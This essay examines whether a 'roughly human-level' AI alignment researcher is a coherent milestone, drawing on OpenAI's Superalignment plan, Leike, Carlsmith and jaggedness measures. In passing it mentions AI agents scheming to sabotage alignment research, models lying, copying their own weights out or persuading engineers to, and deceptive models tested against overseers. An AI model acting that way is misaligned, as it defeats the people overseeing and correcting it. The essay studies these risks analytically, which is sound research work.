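# Is a "roughly human-level" AI alignment researcher a well-defined stage?

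## The plan to have AI do alignment research, and what "human-level" could mean

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Alignment researchers look for training methods that give a model the intended aims, and for tests that show whether the training worked. Much of this work relies on human judgement. People compare a model's answers and mark the better ones, and the developer trains the model to give answers like those.

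That stops working once people can no longer tell which answer is better. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) conceded that nobody knew how to steer a superintelligence, an AI system vastly smarter than people. The company proposed to first build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that does alignment research with little or no human help, and then use it to work on steering a superintelligence. Several other plans include the same middle step, and all of them need someone to be able to tell when a system has reached it.

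### Why give the work to AI

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues that working out how to build superintelligence safely may take an enormous amount of research, that there may be little time for it, and that human researchers are slow and scarce. He worries most that AI labour will speed up the building of stronger AI while safety work still depends on human researchers.

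The first half of that is under way. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) describes AI systems as increasingly integral to research at leading AI companies.

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's effort and later moved to Anthropic, gave a more hopeful version of the argument to Daniel Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). Far more people work on making AI more capable than on aligning it. If AI helps both groups equally, the smaller group gains more, and it can keep growing by buying chips. The assumption of equal help is the weak point, because capabilities researchers can usually measure what they are after by training a model, running a benchmark, adjusting and repeating. Alignment researchers mostly can't, so AI may well learn to do capabilities research first.

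Carlsmith also has an argument that doesn't depend on speed. An AI that does alignment research as well as top experts should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. So if people could build an aligned superintelligence without AI help, they could also build the AI researcher first and have it help them. Carlsmith grants that this doesn't settle the question if aligning a superintelligence is too hard for people and expert-level AI together.

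### A bootstrapping plan in three steps

A bootstrapping plan is one in which each generation of AI helps to align the next, stronger one. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, set out a typical version before criticising it. They work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The plan goes like this:

1. Developers build AI agents, meaning systems that carry out long pieces of work on their own, which can write research code, run experiments and design tests. The developers confirm that these agents are not scheming, that is, not covertly pursuing a hidden objective.
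2. The agents help to gather evidence that the next generation is safe. That generation does the same for its successor, and at each round AI takes over more of the research.
3. People hand over the main responsibility for the research once the agents outperform them at all relevant alignment tasks.

Proponents hope that each generation of AI will be only a little stronger than the last, so that its predecessor can do the research needed to align it. This depends on the first generation, because if the earliest agents are scheming and nobody notices, they can sabotage the research on all later ones.

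The plan can begin with agents that are good at coding and running experiments, even if they are very bad at everything else, but completing it requires agents that are better than people at the whole job of alignment research. Most of the plan happens between these two points, when AI does some of the tasks and people do the rest.

### What alignment researchers do all day

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new training method makes a chatbot more honest. The project would involve at least eight kinds of task:

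- Reading the literature: finding out whether anyone has already tried the method, and on which models.
- Choosing a problem: deciding that honesty under pressure from a user deserves the next three months, and honesty about trivia does not.
- Designing an experiment: working out a situation in which an honest model and a merely agreeable one would behave differently.
- Writing code: building the program that puts the model into that situation a thousand times.
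- Running it: starting the job, noticing at midnight that a third of the runs have crashed, and fixing them.
- Interpreting results: the model lies half as often after training, and someone has to work out whether it has become more honest or has learnt to recognise the test.
- Building arguments: making the case that a result on a small model should hold for a much larger one.
- Judging whether a system is safe: putting this study together with fifty others and estimating the chance that the next model is scheming.

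In the 2023 interview, Leike expected ordinary progress in machine learning to automate implementing and running experiments, leaving alignment teams to automate deciding what to try and what to do next. By January 2026, when Leike published *Alignment is not solved*, Claude was writing almost all of the research code on Leike's side of Anthropic and reading most of the model transcripts. The likely obstacle was research taste, meaning skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results.

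### Four readings of "human-level"

"AGI", for artificial general intelligence, began as a rough label for AI with broad abilities like a person's. Toner (2026), in *The term AGI is almost useless*, complains that it now makes different listeners imagine totally different things. "Human-level" has the same problem, and it can mean at least four things when applied to an alignment researcher.

On the "average" reading of "human-level", a system qualifies if its average score across all the research tasks equals an expert's, so strength on some tasks can make up for weakness on others.

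The every-task reading doesn't allow this trade, because the system has to match the expert at each task separately. Carlsmith's milestone fits this reading. It is AI that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. Probably no living person meets this standard if it is taken strictly, since the field's best programmer is unlikely to also be its best judge of what to study. Whether an AI meets it therefore depends heavily on the expert baseline, the human performance with which a test compares the AI.

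The output reading ignores the separate skills and counts sound work per day or per dollar.

On the replacement reading, a laboratory could give the system a researcher's job and be no worse off. Carlsmith distinguishes the milestone of equaling top experts at every task from an even stronger form of replacement he calls "hand-off", in which people no longer play any meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good. An AI could reach the every-task milestone and still work under human supervision.

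A hypothetical system, Model X, illustrates how much these readings can differ. Its scores are on a scale where an expert gets 100 on every task.

| Research task | Model X (expert = 100) |
|---|---|
| Reading the literature | 180 |
| Choosing a problem | 60 |
| Designing an experiment | 90 |
| Writing code | 170 |
| Running it | 150 |
| Interpreting results | 80 |
| Building arguments | 70 |
| Judging whether a system is safe | 40 |

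The average is 105, so Model X is human-level on the average reading, but a different weighting can reverse that result. If choosing a problem and judging safety count double, because mistakes there do the most harm, the average drops to 94. On the every-task reading, Model X is not human-level, because it trails the expert at five of the eight tasks.

To compare output, suppose an expert costs $20,000 a month and completes one sound study in that month's twenty working days. Model X completes a study every working day for $2,000 each, but only one in four is sound. That makes five sound studies a month at $8,000 each, so Model X appears far more productive than the expert.

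An expert still has to check all twenty studies to find the five sound ones. If each check takes two days, that is forty working days, or two experts for the whole month, and the cost of a sound study rises to $16,000. Model X still passes, but by a much smaller margin. If each check took three days, there would be no saving.

Model X also can't replace anyone who checks the reports. A laboratory with no experts left would receive twenty reports a month and have no good way to tell which to believe.

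Real systems have also met one reading of "human-level" without meeting another. GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark built from realistic tasks in a wide range of American jobs. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on the benchmark soon after its release, yet AI's effect on the economy remained muted.

Ethan Mollick's *The Shape of AI* describes how researchers used GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which are painstaking summaries of medical evidence. This took two days instead of the usual twelve or so work-years, and the model was more accurate than the human reviewers. But it could not open supplementary files or email a study's authors to ask for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, but because of them the work still required a human expert.

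### "Jagged"

A capability profile lists a system's skill at each task relative to that of human experts. Model X's profile is jagged, meaning the model is far above human level at some tasks and below it at others.

The word "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2023). In spring 2023, 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked on realistic assignments for the study. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, then the most capable model, and some had GPT-4 and a short course in how to instruct it.

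On eighteen tasks about inventing and marketing a new product, the consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked about 25% faster. Graders also rated their work higher, by more than 40% in the 2023 working paper and by about 32% in the version published in *Organization Science* in March 2026, as summarised in Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

A different group of consultants worked on a business case that required them to interpret spreadsheet figures using hints in interview notes. Without AI, 84.5% got it right, compared with 70.6% of those who had GPT-4 and 60% of those who had both GPT-4 and the course. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed the hint, and consultants tended to accept its wrong answer.

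Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier", because tasks that look about equally hard to people can fall on opposite sides of it. They chose the business case to be out of GPT-4's reach, so the experiment shows that such tasks existed but gives little evidence of how common they were. It also measured people working with AI, not AI alone. The frontier has moved since 2023, but the experiment is still relevant to alignment research because skilled professionals, doing the sort of work they did every day, could not tell which side of the frontier their task was on.

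Later writers used "jagged" to describe the models themselves instead of the frontier. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) adds that people are jagged too, since nobody is equally good at everything. It calls a model jagged when its strengths and weaknesses differ from the usual human ones.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Jaggedness in research may follow a distinction that Leike drew in a 2024 essay, *Crisp and Fuzzy Tasks*, and that Bowkis and colleagues build on. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has a result that someone can check, and experts agree on the correct answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's findings imply, has no clear criteria of success, and competent experts may disagree about whether an answer is any good.

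These are two ends of a scale, and a fuzzy task is not always hard. Anyone can say whether a picture has a bus in it, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it a picture of a bus.

Of the eight research tasks, writing code and running it are near the crisp end, while choosing a problem, building arguments and judging safety are near the fuzzy end. Judging safety is fuzzy for a reason specific to alignment. The direct test would be to give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does, but nobody can do that safely. Researchers instead study stand-ins, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and then have to judge how much they can infer from the results. Carlsmith draws a similar line between empirical research, which experiments can test, and conceptual research, which people must judge mainly by argument.

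This makes "human-level" hard even to measure. A tester can count right answers on a crisp task, but whether the AI has matched an expert on a fuzzy one depends partly on which expert grades it. *Benchmarking real work* (2026) argues that test collections like HCAST, a set of software tasks, contain too few fuzzy tasks and so may overstate what AI can do on long projects.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters for automating alignment research. Leike thinks it may be manageable, because Leike's colleagues spend very little of their research time on decisions of taste, several areas of alignment now have scores that an AI can work to improve, and an AI with poor taste can try many things and keep the interesting ones. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that tasks that seem crisp also involve fuzzy judgments. For example, an agent that probes a model for bad behaviour has to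 decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret what happens.

Leike's point about time is probably right but of limited importance. A researcher may spend an afternoon choosing a problem and six months working on it, and a bad choice wastes those six months. Trying everything and filtering afterwards helps only if someone can do the filtering, which was the part that took the most work with Model X.

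If AI became good at all eight tasks at about the same time, the four readings would come true more or less together, and "human-level" would name a real stage that planners could wait for. But if AI passed the experts at code long before it could judge whether a system is safe, anyone planning to wait for "human-level" AI would have to specify the task. Which of these has happened since 2022, and how far apart have the milestones been?

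## OpenAI's 2023 plan for a roughly human-level alignment researcher

OpenAI announced its plan in July 2023, but Leike had been arguing for less ambitious versions of it for more than a year. In 2022, as OpenAI's head of alignment, he proposed a "minimal viable product", the start-up term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. This would be an AI system aligned just well enough to speed up research on aligning stronger systems. People might not be able to work out a complete solution to alignment by themselves, but with such a system they might only have to recognise a good idea, for instance by picking the best of a million proposals written by a model.

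OpenAI adopted the idea in August 2022 in *Our approach to alignment research*, where Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote that they needed only "narrower" AI systems, with human-level capabilities "in the relevant domains". They expected such systems to be easier to align than general-purpose ones. Leike went further that December in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. The model would have to exceed human level in only a few domains and could be worse than people in most others. It could know little about biology or physics, and developers might even deliberately damage that knowledge as a precaution. It could also do without internet access, lasting memory and long-term goals.

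So the system Leike had in mind in 2022 was meant to have uneven abilities, and its weaknesses would help keep it safe. But he was clearer about the domains it could do without than about the ones it needed, which matter a lot for safety. A system that is good at coding and statistics sounds fairly harmless, but one that understands how an AI might deceive its overseers, as research on deception presumably requires, sounds more dangerous. OpenAI conceded in its list of limitations that the least capable models that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned.

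The plan also assumed that research is easier to evaluate than to produce. Some of Leike's evidence came from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimated that a NeurIPS paper takes more than a thousand hours to write and about twelve to review. Review committees still agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Leike found this impressive, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, found it "pretty terrible". When two committees disagree, one of them must be wrong, so at least one decision in nine was a mistake.

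The figure is even weaker if the conference rejects most papers. If two committees each accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would agree 62.5% of the time. Reviewers probably do better than that, but a laboratory that sorted its safety research this way would let through a lot of unsound work.

### The announcement

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to pursue the idea. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, led it. The team aimed to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" in four years, which included convincing other machine-learning and safety researchers that it had done so. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power the company had "secured to date".

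In an interview in the summer of 2023 with Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Leike explained that the 20% referred to all the computing power OpenAI already had or had ordered. OpenAI would keep buying chips, so that amount would be a shrinking share of its total. Leike added that the computing power was promised for work on alignment, not necessarily to his team, since another team might be better at running a method on a large scale.

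The human-level researcher was an intermediate goal, and OpenAI listed three steps for aligning the first one:

1. Develop a training method that still works when people can't judge the model's answers unaided. AI systems would help people to evaluate other AI systems, which researchers call scalable oversight. The team would also study how training on tasks people can check carries over to tasks they can't.
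2. Validate the result, with automated searches for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model.
3. Stress-test the whole process by training misaligned models on purpose and seeing whether the team's methods catch them.

Leike gave Filan an example of how to measure progress on the first step. Researchers plant a subtle bug in a piece of code, or have a model do so. They train one copy of a model to tell the flawed version from the original, which shows whether the model can detect the bug. Then they ask another copy to review the code, and they count how often it mentions the bug. If the model can detect many more bugs than it mentions, its reviews are leaving out problems it could have reported. The test can work even on code too complicated for people to judge as a whole, because someone can check the planted bug by itself.

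Filan worried that models might learn to write critiques that merely sound good to people, and that people who relied on those critiques would then get better at rewarding the same fault. Leike called this a valid concern and proposed to measure it by deliberately training a deceptive model and seeing how much effort it took to get the model past the overseers.

None of these steps would make a model clever enough to do research. Leike told Wiblin that making models that capable wasn't Superalignment's job and would happen anyway. The team wanted to be ready to align a system "roughly as smart as the smartest humans who are doing alignment research". That sounds like a much more demanding target than the "narrower" systems described in 2022.

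Leike also gave Filan a timeline, working backwards from the deadline. The team would want a good idea of which techniques could align the automated researcher by mid-2025. It would want to have mostly finished the researcher by mid-2026, which would leave a year to work on aligning superintelligence. If models weren't capable enough by then, the project would take longer, but the problem would also be less urgent.

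### What Leike meant by "human-level"

When Filan asked what a human-level alignment researcher would look like, Leike described handing over tasks gradually, although the schedule suggests a single machine that is either finished or not. He said the skills of AI systems don't match those of people. The language models of 2023 were vastly better than people at translation and at remembering facts, but worse at arithmetic. He focused on which kinds of task the team could hand over, and in which order. As AI took on more of them, people would concentrate on the rest.

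Filan checked with Leike that OpenAI would automate the tasks everyone on its alignment team does, one type at a time, rather than replace the team's members one by one. Leike said that was how he pictured it, although the really large gains in output would come only once AI was doing almost everything.

This is task-by-task delegation, handing each kind of research task to AI once AI is good and trustworthy enough to do it. Leike described this approach within weeks of announcing the plan for a "roughly human-level" researcher. The approach doesn't depend on any of the four readings of that phrase.

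Filan asked whether it would be a problem if the system were far above human level at some tasks. Leike replied that it depended on the tasks. He didn't find a model that knows a great many facts particularly scary. He worried about a model that could lie consistently, copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company's computers, or persuade an engineer to copy them out. He said the team could measure those skills separately and compare them with the model's usefulness for research.

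On this account, the plan needs a system whose useful skills are high enough while its dangerous skills are still low enough, whatever its average skill level. Such a system may never exist, because the two sets of skills overlap. An AI that studies deception has to understand deception, and one that runs experiments across a company's servers will know how to navigate them. Leike told Filan that the order in which skills arrive was "an empirical question" and very hard to predict.

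He hoped to limit the danger by giving models only small jobs. A model could read a finished paper and suggest the next experiments without pursuing any goal beyond its answer. A program could then chain these jobs, using one call to the model to write the code for an experiment, another to read the results and another to propose what to do next.

Filan thought deciding what to do next was a substantial job, because whoever looks at the results and picks the next project needs the full context, including what it would take to solve the problem in four years. Leike agreed that the model would need this context but said people could put it in the instructions. The team would not have to train the model on how whole projects turn out, because a person could judge each suggestion as it came by asking whether it looked better than any direction they would have thought of. Leike compared this to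 OpenAI's work on mathematics, in which people had graded every step of a solution, not just the final answer. This approach might produce a weaker researcher, but the model would be for internal use and wouldn't have to compete with other companies' products.

Leike's reply addresses the danger well, because a model rewarded for each small step has less to gain from schemes that take months to succeed. It addresses the difficulty less well, because the person who approves each suggestion now has to judge the research as a whole. A grader in mathematics can usually tell whether a step follows, but Leike said in the interview that alignment experts disagree a lot about which directions are promising. Building research out of small tasks therefore either automates only the well-defined work, leaving people with the vaguest part, or trains the model to propose whatever looks good to them.

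### The objection that it would also do capabilities research

Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for committing serious resources to alignment but was deeply sceptical of its plan. He argued that alignment draws on general skills and knowledge, so a human-level alignment researcher would also be "a human-level AI capabilities researcher". It could work just as well on making AI more powerful, and so could help bring about the superintelligence that OpenAI was preparing for.

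In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike wrote that most alignment work is ordinary machine-learning research. People look at data and plots, write code and train models. A system that could do most of this work could therefore also do most of the work of improving AI.

Leike didn't really dispute the point. In a long comment under Mowshowitz's post, he replied that automated machine-learning research was coming with or without the Superalignment team, which didn't want to speed it up and only wanted to make the first capable system trustworthy enough to use for alignment. *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* gives three further replies. First, automation would let a laboratory that was worried about its safety methods move chips to alignment, which is easier than asking colleagues to stop work they are excited about. Second, researchers could concentrate on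 automating tasks that help alignment more than capabilities, such as finding better projects to work on, although Leike saw that as the task he would least like to entrust to a model whose alignment was in doubt. Third, past progress had come mostly from computing power, whose use had doubled about every 3.4 months, while efficiency had doubled only every 16 months. If that continued, automating research would speed up progress less than people feared, but Leike didn't put much weight on this argument.

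Mowshowitz saw "it will happen anyway" as a reason for deep pessimism. He is right that it offers no comfort, but it does justify the team's work, because if such systems are coming regardless, someone should be finding out how to align them. The argument about moving chips is weaker, since it shows only that a company could move them, not that it would.

Mowshowitz also doubted that anyone could build a system at roughly human level. He thought a system below that level would be useless for the purpose, and one above it would be too strong to align, perhaps without anyone noticing. Since AI and people are good at different things, he wasn't sure that "human-level" existed. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reprinted, Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, similarly asked Leike how OpenAI would ensure that the system was human-level and no more.

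Leike replied to Mowshowitz that language models were moving through the human range fairly slowly. He said GPT-4 was better than some people and worse than others at many tasks, and overall perhaps at the level of a well-read undergraduate. He expected a period in which models would be very useful for alignment research, and thought developers could track the models' progress and be ready when that period came.

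"Well-read undergraduate" describes an average across skills. That average can rise slowly through the human range while some skills quickly pass it, and if the dangerous ones are among those, there could be no useful period at all. Mowshowitz guessed that AI would become superhuman at detecting problems that resemble past ones while it was still worse than people at noticing new kinds. That order would be bad for alignment because the failures that matter most may be ones nobody has seen before. Neither he nor Leike had much evidence about the order in 2023.

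### What would be left to solve

Filan also argued that a useful automated researcher would have to be clever, creative, able to plan, and very good at thinking about how AI systems go wrong. He asked what problems would remain for it to solve if OpenAI could make such a system trustworthy.

Leike answered that aligning a system about as capable as people is a different problem from aligning one that is vastly smarter. He expected to align the human-level system by extending existing methods, with AI helping people check the system's work. He didn't claim to know what a superintelligence would need, but thought it might be something quite different, perhaps formal verification or a learning algorithm with theoretical guarantees. The first automated researcher would start by aligning the next version of itself, not a superintelligence. Leike told Wiblin that people only ever have to align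 the next generation, and that if they can do that, an AI as smart as they are can too.

He compared the plan to the history of compilers, the programs that turn code into instructions a machine can run. Writing a modern compiler in raw machine code would be insane, but programmers can write a very simple one that way and then use it to compile a better one.

Mowshowitz compared AIs aligning other AIs to a game of telephone. If A aligns B, B aligns C and C aligns D, each step passes on the flaws of the one before and probably adds some. Leike replied that people would still be doing the aligning. If an AI invents a better training technique and people use it to train the next model, or to retrain the same one, they have taken only an idea from the AI.

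I think the idea also has to be one people can check, which is why the AI's level matters. Leike made the same assumption in January 2026, writing in *Alignment is not solved* that his team could read and understand a human-level automated researcher's work because it is in their own field. That is plausible for any single paper. But Leike had told Filan that if the AI amounted to millions of virtual people, nobody could look at everything it did. So even if each piece of work were at human level, there could be far too much of it to check.

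### From OpenAI to Anthropic

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in less than a year, after Sutskever and Leike left the company in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received the promised computing power. OpenAI's promise was flexible, since it covered four years and, as Leike had explained, the computing power would not necessarily go to that team. Even so, the report counts against Leike's argument that companies would shift chips to alignment when they needed to.

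The episode provides almost no evidence about whether a human-level researcher is possible or what one would look like. Leike said in 2023 that his team had tried to use GPT-4 for alignment research and that it "was just not very useful". The team disbanded before it could try the plan on much better models.

Leike kept this goal when he moved to Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved*, he restated it as building a model that is as good as his team at alignment research and that the team trusts more than itself. He now thought this was in sight, and expected to get there through many small improvements to existing models, with no sharp transition. Every Claude model since Sonnet 3.7 (early 2025) had passed the brainstorming interview his team uses to assess researchers. In an informal poll in late 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their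 AI assistants and coding tools.

Both results are weak measurements. An interview covers a small part of the job, and the poll measured managers' opinions of the tools' value. If the poll is taken at face value, AI was very valuable to the team but still far from replacing it. Leike also reported little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, after his team had spent much of 2025 on them. Work toward the aim has continued since the OpenAI team ended. In August 2026, Anthropic published experiments with AI agents as alignment researchers and cited Leike and Sutskever's 2023 work in explaining why laboratories might hand such research over to AI.

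### Whether the plan needed a threshold

Each kind of alignment research task could have its own threshold for being handed over to AI, with separate limits on dangerous skills, so the handover never required a single threshold. Leike made roughly this point the same month OpenAI announced the plan.

His argument that the plan would succeed, however, depends on the every-task reading of "human-level", or at least on the AI matching the smartest people at every task the solution requires. He reasoned that if those people could work out how to align a superintelligence, so could an AI as smart as they are. But an AI that writes superb code and chooses poor problems can't do everything that people who are good at both can do.

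If people fill in for the AI where it is weak, the argument needs no threshold. Researchers with an AI should be able to do anything they could do without one, unless they defer to it where it is wrong, as the Boston consultants did with GPT-4. But the research could then go only as fast as people did their share, and Leike told Filan that if AI progress became very fast, keeping up might take thousands of years' worth of research every week. People could not stay involved in each decision at that speed. Before they stepped back, they would have to know that the AI was good enough at the work they had still been doing.

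## Google DeepMind's measure of jaggedness, and the argument that AI is never human-level at everything

Leike's version of the plan depends on the order in which an AI's skills surpass people's. Comparing skills as different as coding and judgement requires a common scale, and Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed one in January 2026. Their paper mostly describes the method; they illustrated it with two models and two tasks and left the actual measurement to others.

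### How to draw a jaggedness profile

The first step is to choose a list of tasks. It could be one of the lists of ten to twenty cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, that psychologists already have, but without further research it is hard to know whether a model with a good memory score would be useful in a job. A list of practical skills, such as writing or coding, is closer to real work but can become unmanageably long (one European catalogue has about 14,000 skills). A third kind of list starts from what people use AI for, so it always lags behind what AI can do. For alignment research, practical skills are the natural choice, and the eight tasks of the honesty project would be enough.

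The human reference can be either ordinary adults or experts at the task. Morris and colleagues use a group's average because any single person's abilities are also uneven.

The third step converts each score into a distance from that average. If the model scores x, the human average is μ and the human standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely people's scores spread) is σ, then

z = (x − μ) / σ

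A z of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the average person in the reference group. Morris and colleagues cap z at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one vastly superhuman skill doesn't swamp everything else. The list of capped scores is the jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of those scores around their own average z̄:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

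where N is the number of tasks. A model that is equally good, or equally bad, at everything relative to people has a J of 0.

In the worked example, the maths test is AIME 2025, a competition for strong American school students. The human average is 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, a z of 1.99, which puts it in about the top 3%. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, people average 64.2% and the model scored 41%, which puts it in about the bottom 16%.

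| Model | Maths (z) | Visual puzzles (z) | Average | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 3 Pro is less jagged than its predecessor because it improved most where its predecessor was weak. But when it passed the human average on puzzles, it was already in about the top 1% at maths. The example also compares it with maths students, who count as experts, and with puzzle solvers who don't, so some of the jaggedness may come from the choice of comparison groups.

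The method also applies to Model X, the hypothetical researcher with an average score of 105. Suppose experts' scores have a standard deviation of 20 on every task. Model X then gets the maximum z of 3 for reading the literature and for writing code, and the minimum of −3 for judging whether a system is safe. Its average z is 0.06, almost exactly that of an expert, and its J is 2.26 out of a maximum of 3.

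### What the measure is good for

Morris and colleagues want developers to publish profiles so that people can compare the dangers models pose as well as their capabilities. A model that is very persuasive but often wrong calls for different precautions from one that is good at hacking and easy to trick into misbehaving. Tracking profiles over time could also give early warning. For example, a jump in coding and other AI research skills might mean that AI was about to speed up its own development, even if models were still poor at coming up with new ideas.

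Morris and colleagues argue that jaggedness can make a model more or less dangerous. A model with superhuman coding and little common sense could do damage by pursuing a badly specified task. But a jagged model may also need people to help it past its weak spots, which makes it less likely to escape their control. Complex harmful plans tend to need many skills at once, so Morris and colleagues also want to track the "floor", the minimum level a model reaches across all its skills.

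For a bootstrapping plan, the profile is much more useful than the index. A model that is excellent at persuasion and poor at judging safety has the same J as one with those scores swapped, but only the second is one anyone would want in charge of safety research. Because scores are capped at three standard deviations above experts, J is also 0 for any model that exceeds the cap at every task, however much its skills differ, and those differences might be largest at that stage.

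### The argument from the latest date

The argument that AI is never merely human-level at everything goes like this:

1. Take all the skills that a job requires, and let T(i) be the date on which AI first matches experts at skill i.
2. No AI is human-level at the whole list until the latest of these dates.
3. By then, the skills that AI matched earlier have had time to improve further.
4. So the first AI that is at least human-level at everything is already well above human level at much of it.

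The argument holds only if AI skills reach human level at different dates and keep improving afterwards. A skill might stop improving at human level if a model learnt it only by imitating experts, or if experts already do the task almost perfectly.

An example with five research skills illustrates the size of the effect. All the dates are invented, and the AI is assumed to improve at every skill by one standard deviation of expert ability a year. The last three columns show how far the AI is from the average expert on three dates.

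| Skill | Matches experts | January 2030 | July 2031 | January 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | January 2030 | 0 | +1.5 | +3 |
| Running experiments | July 2030 | −0.5 | +1 | +2.5 |
| Designing experiments | July 2031 | −1.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Building arguments | July 2032 | −2.5 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Judging safety | January 2033 | −3 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Average | | −1.5 | 0 | +1.5 |

In July 2031 the AI is human-level on the average reading, although it writes better code than about 93% of experts and is worse than about 93% of them at judging safety. It meets the every-task reading eighteen months later, when it codes better than about 999 experts in 1,000. It never resembles a human researcher, and J is 1.14 on all three dates.

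Rough estimates of such dates exist. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, written by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab at the end of August 2026, places models and nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, on the same scales. It separates four kinds of skill and gives usable forecasts for three. On scientific knowledge, every model since 2023 on that scale is above the human groups. On agentic work, meaning long tasks with many steps, the best models were just reaching the level of skilled non-specialists and were on course to pass committees of experts by mid-2027. On abstract puzzles, they were on course to match domain experts in spring 2027 and the top performers in mid-2028.

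By these figures, about four years separate the first and last dates at which AI matches domain experts. The dates are less credible than their order. The scores behind them cover only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and test, and four of the ten runs of the analysis placed the human groups differently, which moved the dates by months or years. The science tests also depend more on broad recall than on the ability to do research.

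### Older versions of the argument

The idea is much older than the word "jagged". AI Impacts (2014), a project that studies the future of AI, warned that if "human-level" means at least as good as a person at each mental skill, the first such machine will be much better than people at many of them. It "may not seem 'human-level' so much as 'very super-human'". The page has since changed, but Katja Grace (2014) used the same words that September in *Superintelligence Reading Group*, to introduce a discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

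One reader in that discussion cited the book's image of AI progress as a train that doesn't slow down at "Humanville". That image is about speed, but Grace's point applies even if progress is very slow. There would still be no single moment when AI reached human level if its different abilities got there years apart.

Grace also considered a looser definition, under which a machine is human-level if it is competitive with a person overall, even if it is better at some skills and worse at others. But companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, so a microscope might count as superhuman. Grace therefore kept the stricter definition, and warned that predictions about human-level AI might come true before any AI met that definition.

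This could easily happen in research. *When human level is the wrong threshold for AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the first chess program to beat the best grandmasters very likely had worse intuition than they did and won by searching through far more moves. An AI with mediocre research taste might similarly make up for it by trying everything, as Leike hopes, if someone can filter the results. The latest T(i) would then be the wrong date to wait for, because the AI could do the job before it had all the skills people use for it.

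### One general ability?

A sceptic could reply that the skills aren't really separate. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, which suggests that a single general ability underlies most of the skills. If so, the list of dates T(i) might make progress look more fragmented than it is.

Models that rank high on one benchmark do tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on two benchmarks (1 would mean identical rankings), and 0.68 when the benchmarks come from different categories. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single dimension captures about half of the variation in scores. A second dimension, which captures much less of the variation, distinguishes models that are good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and advanced maths. Most of these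 models were versions of Claude.

Some of this agreement only reflects the passage of time. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that models released years apart will differ on almost any task. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, measured this effect in 96 versions of recent models that had scores on all twelve benchmarks studied. The leading factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. Removing the effect of date cut the factor's share by 14.9 percentage points, but it remained dominant. Still, several factors predicted a model's score on a benchmark left out of the analysis slightly better than one factor did, at least with the simpler statistical methods that fitted best.

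Even if the sceptic is entirely right that one factor explains everything, AI could still be jagged. In the illustration above, all five skills rise in step, so they correlate perfectly between the AI of 2030 and the AI of 2033, yet the AI is just as jagged at the end as at the start. Correlations between benchmarks come from comparing models with each other, so they can't rule out jaggedness, which comes from comparing models with people.

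Actual models look somewhat like this. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) describes AI systems that have much the same relative strengths and weaknesses and differ mainly in overall ability. They are strongest in factual memory, language and social cognition, and weakest in areas such as planning actions. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that its analysis couldn't rely on a single scale because most people find the abstract puzzles easy and do little better than chance on the hard science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

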